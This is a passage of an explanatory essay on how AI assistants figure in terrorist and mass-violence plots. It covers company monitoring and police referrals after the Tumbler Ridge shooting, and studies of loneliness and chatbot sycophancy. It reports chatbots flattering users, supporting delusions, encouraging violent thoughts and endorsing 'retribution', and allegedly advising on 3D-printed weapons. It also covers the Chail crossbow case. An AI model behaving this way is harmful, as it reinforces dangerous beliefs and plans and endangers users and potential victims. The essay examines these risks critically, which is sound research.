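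Matthew Livelsberger, the Las Vegas attacker, had been a US Army Green Beret. He reportedly used ChatGPT among other tools, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave him only information that was already public. Even if that is right, an assistant can save a plotter time by finding and explaining public information, though someone with Livelsberger's training probably needed less help than most.

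The Palm Springs bomber also seems to have had human help. Federal prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, with supplying material for the bomb, but Park died in custody before a trial. If the charge was true, the bomber still needed an accomplice even with the assistant's help, and the accomplice did not report him.

None of this evidence can show what an attacker would have done without an assistant. Chat records can show what the attacker asked, but a suspect who credits AI may be boasting or trying to shift the blame.

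Organized groups use assistants too. Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. Both of its factions used several companies' models to plan attacks and solve technical problems, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). For one former fighter, AI had taken over part of a teacher's work. He told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

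His account is evidence that fighters valued the help, but it cannot show that more of their attacks succeeded. It is also unclear which models the fighters were describing, because sources date the interviews differently. The Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026, but Small Wars Journal places most of them in 2023 and 2024, when assistants were much less capable.

### More use without a clear gain in capability

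In December 2025 Broekaert and Webber reported a "notable rise" in the use of AI to prepare attacks. In the cases they collected, plotters used it to learn, to picture their attacks and to refine their plans in conversation. Three months earlier, Wells had called terrorists' adoption of AI slow and mostly experimental, and found no significant change in what they could do.

Both can be right, because a count of cases does not measure capability. Wells expected AI to appear in more investigations as ordinary people began using assistants in place of search engines. If plotters adopt assistants at the same rate as everyone else, AI will turn up in more plots even if it makes none of them more dangerous.

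Other specialists also see little more than a gain in efficiency. Adam Hadley, founder of Tech Against Terrorism, said in July 2025 that terrorists were using AI "to accelerate existing activities", according to ADF Magazine (2026). WaterISAC's *Understanding Terrorists Increasing Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that his organisation's tracker contained more than 30 cases a year later. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

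European figures show no sign that greater use of AI has led to more attacks. EU countries reported 58 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2024, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They reported 45 in 2025, according to Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), most of them involving lone actors or small cells using simple methods. But totals this small vary from year to year for many reasons. Arrests also rose from 449 to 486, so police may have stopped more people before they had a definite plan.

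A better test would compare plotters who used an assistant with similar plotters who did not, to see whether the first group attempted more difficult attacks or failed less often. Even that comparison could be misleading. If an assistant lets some people avoid confiding in anyone, police will foil fewer of their plots, and those who give up will never appear in the data.

Wells found that organized criminals had adopted AI much faster than terrorists, especially for fraud. He considered whether terrorists lacked resources or had leaders too old or set in their ways to see AI's value. Neither explanation convinced him, since many tools are free and long-established criminal groups use them. Part of the reason may be that fraudsters can try repeatedly and quickly learn what works. The article in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal suggests that terrorists may also hold back because they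 worry about who can see what they type.

### What a company can see

Plotters have reason to worry about using an assistant, because the company that runs it can block a dangerous request, close the user's account or alert the police. Stored conversations can also become evidence after an attack. A plotter who turns to an assistant instead of a friend or accomplice may still reveal the plan to the company's reviewers.

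The company may have a detailed account of violent thoughts that the user has told nobody else. But unlike a friend, it may not know who the user is, whether they have just lost a job, or whether they are writing a novel. A relative may stay silent out of loyalty. The company's staff will not have that reason, but they have promised users privacy and have far too many conversations to read.

A shooting in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, showed how a company can notice a danger without preventing an attack. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself on 10 February 2026. Her victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

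OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that an automated system had flagged the account. Human reviewers decided that she had broken the rules but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for going to the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that staff had considered referring the account to police. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

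OpenAI behaved much like the many friends and relatives who notice something alarming and do not report it. Closing the account took away one source of help, but it also meant the company could no longer see what the user was thinking. Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

The published evidence cannot establish what part the assistant played or whether it changed the outcome. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes media allegations from November that it gave her practical advice and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If so, it acted as both teacher and confidant, and any conversations after June 2025 must have taken place on a different account from the one OpenAI closed. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce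 documents about her use of ChatGPT, but the company has asked a court to review the order.

A referral also might not have prevented the shooting. The killer in Southport had been referred to the authorities three times before his attack. But a referral would have given Canadian police a chance to investigate seven months before the shooting.

### Reporting rules after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI changed its own rules first. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method or a date. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the June 2025 account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

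These commitments are voluntary, and it is uncertain whether Canadian law already required OpenAI to warn anyone, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). Several victims and their families have sued the company. In July the provincial government was planning legal action over the company's failure to notify police (Strickland, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). In September the province's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

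The federal government introduced its own legislation, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), on 10 June. It would require companies that run chatbots to reduce the risk of harmful content and to take measures in a crisis. They would also have to describe any procedures they have for alerting police to serious risks and publish how often they do so, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, a law firm's guide. On this description, the bill would make companies disclose their threshold for alerting police but would not set one. A new commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*. On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, which was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed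 for amendments* (2026).

### Privacy and false alarms

A lower threshold would catch more plotters but would also send more innocent people's conversations to the police. In an invented example, a service has 100 million users, 20 of whom reveal a real plan to kill. Software flags 18 of them, along with 1 in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Under a strict rule, human reviewers refer 9 of the 18 plotters and about 100 of the other people flagged. Under a looser rule, they refer 15 plotters and about 1,000 others.

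| Rule | Plotters referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that concern a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| Looser | 15 | 1,000 | About 1 in 68 |

The looser rule identifies six more plotters and exposes 900 more innocent people to the police. Whether that is worth it depends partly on the response to each referral, because a quiet visit by a mental health worker does much less harm to an innocent person than an armed raid. If only 1 referral in 68 involves a real plotter, officers may also start to treat referrals as routine.

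Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, wants a law that makes companies report serious threats but is narrow enough to protect privacy. But she thought a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). If she is right, such a law might not have led to a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case.

Critics also fear that companies would report too much. Geist (2026) objected in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* to using an earlier online harms bill to regulate private conversations with chatbots. After the government introduced C-34, a civil liberties group argued in the Epoch Times essay *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that vague duties and large fines would push companies to monitor users more closely and report them more often. The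 argument is plausible because a company risks a national scandal if it fails to report a killer, but only a complaint if it reports a harmless user.

Independent reviewers might weaken that incentive. The technology law clinic CIPPIC describes discussions about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides whether to alert the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns about the limits of relying on law enforcement. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may also stop describing them to an assistant if they expect the police to read the conversation, and the company would then lose its chance to direct that person to help.

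None of these safeguards applies to a model that runs entirely on the user's own computer. No company receives the conversation, so nobody can close an account or make a referral. C-34 would not cover such a model either, because it defines a chatbot service as one that communicates over the internet. In the formula for secrecy, a local model is close to the case where the assistant never exposes the plot. Company monitoring still helps when people choose a familiar commercial service, as Livelsberger and Van Rootselaar did, but it will protect the public less as models that run at home improve.

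### Could AI agents replace a group?

An assistant that only answers questions leaves the work to the user, while AI agents can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Kempkey and colleagues cite agents that have run laboratory experiments with robotic equipment and others that can break into computer systems almost unaided. Agents could in principle take over some of the jobs that a group divides among researchers, organizers, buyers and people who carry out the attack.

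AI agents would be most useful for work with information, such as reading, scheduling and correspondence. Kempkey and colleagues think agents are weakest at carrying out the physical steps of a plan, but expect them to improve as they gain access to robots and purchasing systems. For now, somebody still has to obtain things, store them and be present, and each of these steps can involve a stranger who might report the plan, as a serviceman reported Moutaux.

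Shapiro's trade-off between security and control helps explain why a leader might prefer an AI agent to a recruit. Human operatives sometimes steal money or want more violence than their leader does, and an agent that simply followed orders would remove such disagreements. But a commercial agent might refuse the task, and instructions to it would pass through a company's computers, so the leader would still have problems with both control and secrecy.

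Aum's history suggests that agents could not replace everything human accomplices provide. Agents might have given Asahara more accurate reports than subordinates who exaggerated their progress to please him, but they could not have brought him followers' savings, secluded property or people willing to release sarin on the subway. Aum's members also kept one another motivated through years of failure. An agent may keep working without its user's attention, but the user can still tire of the project, and the agent cannot make them care about the result.

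Boko Haram's use of AI has so far created new jobs for its members, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of Juelich's research. Its leaders set up dedicated teams, brought in trainers from other countries and allowed only trusted operators to use the tools. That restriction suggests the leaders worried about losing control of the technology.

Agents might also help separate groups work together. Kempkey and colleagues consider this unlikely to increase attacks in the near term but a realistic possibility later. They are less confident in this part of their analysis than in the rest because it has no precedent. Iran took four decades to build its network of allied armed groups through training, weapons and money. Software could handle much of the routine communication in such a network, but how it would create trust is less clear. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of Indonesian terrorist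 networks, which found that trust in operational leaders did more than ideology to hold members together.

A lone actor has no such relationships to replace and so might gain the most from an AI agent, which could let one person do paperwork and research that once needed several. That person would still have to do the physical work and decide whether to continue after each failure.

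## Chatbots, isolation and encouragement to violence

Someone who plans an attack with an assistant's help may still have friends and relatives who could talk them out of it. But people who take their questions and troubles to a chatbot may see less of their friends and relatives, and a chatbot that agrees with whatever they write will not restrain them as those people might. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on ordinary users, hardly any of whom are likely to be violent.

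### Experiments on loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voice styles, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, could have caused both changes.

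The random assignment does allow comparisons between kinds of chatbot. With time spent held constant, people who used voice ended up a little less lonely than people who used text, with coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. People who discussed personal topics ended up a little lonelier than people who chose their own topics (0.03). Adjusting for time is questionable because voice led people to talk for longer.

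The trial's results for heavy users are only correlations. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day finished the month lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03) and socialized less (−0.05), even after adjustment for their initial loneliness and socializing. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship ended that month might have talked more because they were lonely. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a chatbot.

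In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. The 14-day group also saw other people in person more often (0.18 standard deviations), although their mood and general well-being did not clearly change.

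Most of these people had used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than for company. In about 8 per cent of the written answers, participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If a person planning an attack stops asking others for such help, those people have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

The effects are modest and based on self-reports. Participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 per cent) than the 14-day group (14 per cent), though Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for this. About a fifth of those who finished the 14 days had broken the rules, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

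Trials of companion chatbots have had mixed results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who chatted every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the relief after each session is better established than any lasting benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a longer trial, apparently the trial of the companion app Replika described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.

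For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered a model to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, but had no clear effect on their social health. So people can become attached to a chatbot within a month without a clear change in their human relationships.

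| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Main social result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Voice or text | Voice users slightly less lonely |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | 14 days or one day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after 14 days |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model | No clear difference (0.04 standard deviations) |
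| *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183, three weeks | AI companion or word games | No overall effect |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One week | Chatbot or control activity | Less lonely after each session |

A month may be too short for a chatbot to displace a friendship. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and they had chosen to use a companion rather than being assigned to.

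Loneliness is an imperfect measure of social ties. A person may feel less lonely after an evening with a chatbot and still have nobody who would notice a plan for an attack or give them a reason to abandon it.

Apparently no study has yet linked chatbot use to the rate of mass-casualty attacks, and trials of this size are too small to find a link. The 180 attackers in the Secret Service's five-year data amount to about 36 a year among roughly 260 million American adults. At that rate, researchers would have to repeat a four-week trial of 1,000 people about 100,000 times to expect one attacker among the participants.

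A small average effect could still matter if it reached the loneliest people. Zhao and colleagues found a difference in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness follows a bell curve and AI use raises everyone's by that amount, the share of people more than three standard deviations above the old average would rise from 1.35 to 1.87 per thousand, an increase of 38 per cent. The number of attackers might not rise by as much, or at all, since nearly all very lonely people are harmless and many attackers are not especially isolated.

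### When a chatbot agrees with its user

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with its user even when agreement is not warranted. When someone blames all their troubles on one group of people, a sycophantic chatbot may supply further reasons for the grievance, whereas a friend may object, change the subject or ask what has happened.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied how such agreement affects people's relationships. In the main experiment, with 1,364 Americans, some participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed their views and others with one that stayed neutral, every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), but they spent as much time with other people.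 By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

A shorter experiment with 592 people is more relevant to attackers who confide in others. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more likely to feel they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26 standard deviations). If people with violent plans react the same way, some may never tell a friend who would have argued with them or called the police.

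Many users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt understood, while people who preferred the challenging chatbot more often valued its objectivity.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a conflict. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase in blame towards the other person. Both findings could be right if people think no worse of the other person but feel less need to make peace.

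Repeated agreement can strengthen a belief even in someone who weighs evidence carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man sees a 10 per cent chance that his colleagues are plotting against him, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes that an assistant is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong, so each time it agrees he doubles the odds:

odds after n agreements = (1/9) × 2ⁿ

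After five agreements the odds are 32 to 9, a probability of 78 per cent. If the assistant would have agreed in any case, its answers were not evidence. He could avoid the mistake if he knew exactly how sycophantic the assistant was, but a general warning may not be enough. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle users' attachment to them, cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which sustained sycophancy can lead even an ideally rational user into a spiral of delusion. In that model, neither warning users about sycophancy nor preventing the chatbot from making false statements is enough to prevent this.

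Recent models are still often sycophantic. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them with a simulated user who pressed for agreement over five messages, on everyday subjects such as work, health and family. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate, giving way or flattering the user in 26 per cent of conversations, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 27 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 64 per cent. Of these failures, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy.

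An instruction to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's failure rate to 3 per cent. But in conversations that tested emotional support, the model then ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings 16 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent. A resentful person treated this coldly may look for a more agreeable chatbot. Another instruction, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, reduced sycophancy to 8 per cent without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned that instruction to their own test.

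### Replies to delusions and violent thoughts

A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous when the user has lost touch with reality. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) built 30 fictional users from reports of real cases and had them talk to six models while becoming more distressed. When the users expressed delusions, fewer than 5 per cent of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported those delusions, compared with 41 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53 and 61 per cent for three smaller models that anyone can download.

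A person with violent delusions who ran one of these small models at home could therefore get more agreement and less oversight than on a leading commercial service. The study is weaker evidence about violence towards others, because the last stage of its conversations combined intent to harm others with suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. In 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts about others. According to the paper's chart, the chatbots encouraged these thoughts in 33 per cent of cases and discouraged violence in 17 per cent. One passage in the text gives 17 per cent as the figure for encouragement, possibly because the two figures were mixed up.

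One user threatened to kill staff at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and endorsed "retribution" if he still wanted it afterwards. A friend might also have missed the danger, but would probably not have accepted that the girlfriend had been murdered.

Moore and colleagues chose people who had come to harm, so their percentages do not apply to chatbot users in general. The 82 messages may also come from only a few of the 19 people. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models may respond better, as the results for GPT-5.5 suggest.

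### Jaswant Singh Chail

The best-documented case of a would-be killer confiding in a chatbot is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle at Christmas 2021. He was 19 and lived with his family. His twin sister had left for university the year before, and his grandmother had died. A psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution described him as socially isolated, lonely and angry. Because he pleaded guilty, the fullest public account is the judge's, in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

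Chail began planning the attack before he started using the chatbot. He told the psychiatrist that he had decided in early 2021 to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops shot Indian civilians. He applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family, and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika on 2 December and created a companion called Sarai.

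Within three days he had told Sarai that he was an assassin. Later he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could. But on 11 December, when he wrote that he would probably die, it had answered that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, yet agreed that they would be united in death.

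Chail wrote in his journal that he had lied to almost everyone except Sarai. He told his family that he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. His family and friends had no warning until Christmas morning, when he sent a video announcing his plan to his sister and about thirty other people. By then he was already in the castle's private grounds, and it was too late for them to stop him.

He gave himself up to a police officer four minutes after sending the video. He later told police he had remembered that Sarai had said his purpose was to live, and had realised he was not a killer. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan, so the chatbot that had reassured him about the attack also helped to end it.

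The claim that Replika encouraged him to attack comes mainly from the psychiatrists. Dr Brown, who treated him, thought his lonely and suicidal state made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given. Professor Blackwood, for the prosecution, thought its supportive replies "may have served to bolster and reinforce" his intentions. The judge reported both opinions but adopted neither as a finding about what caused the attack.

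The judge concluded that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas Day and believed he was communicating through the chatbot with an angel he would join after death. But he found that the idea of killing the Queen came before the mental illness and "was not itself a product of" it. He sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital. He reduced the sentence because of Chail's mental disorder, but not because of anything the chatbot had written. The case therefore shows a chatbot supporting an existing plan. Nobody can know whether, without the chatbot, Chail would have stayed away from Windsor or stopped once he got there.

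### Chatbots that dissuade

Chatbots can also discourage people from doing harm. When users in Moore and colleagues' study expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed them to outside help in 56 per cent of cases, although they encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10 per cent. The chatbots responded much better to suicidal thoughts than to violent ones, perhaps because developers had paid more attention to suicide.

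Referring isolated users to a doctor or a crisis line can also restore the human contact they lack. Aquilina and colleagues found that several models recognised distress as readily in delusional users as in others, but were much less likely to direct the delusional users to help. Instructions to check for delusions and guidance on how to respond improved the models' replies but did not fully close the gap.

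Chatbots can also weaken some of the beliefs that might motivate an attack. In experiments by Costello and colleagues in 2024, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a model that argued against it. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes the resulting falls in belief, of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, as unusually large. Its own experiments suggest that factual argument produced most of the effect. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to persuade them and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message, but it shrank substantially when they told the AI not to use facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to theories about events that are still developing.

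These results show that evidence can persuade some people who believe conspiracy theories, contrary to a common view. It is less certain that the method would prevent violence. The experiments measured belief, and a person can stop believing a theory but still feel the anger that made it attractive. Someone close to carrying out an attack may also be more committed to the belief than a volunteer in a study.

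Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. The model could persuade people in both directions. The researchers then had it correct every false claim it had made, but a user who has chosen a chatbot because it agrees with them will not get that correction.
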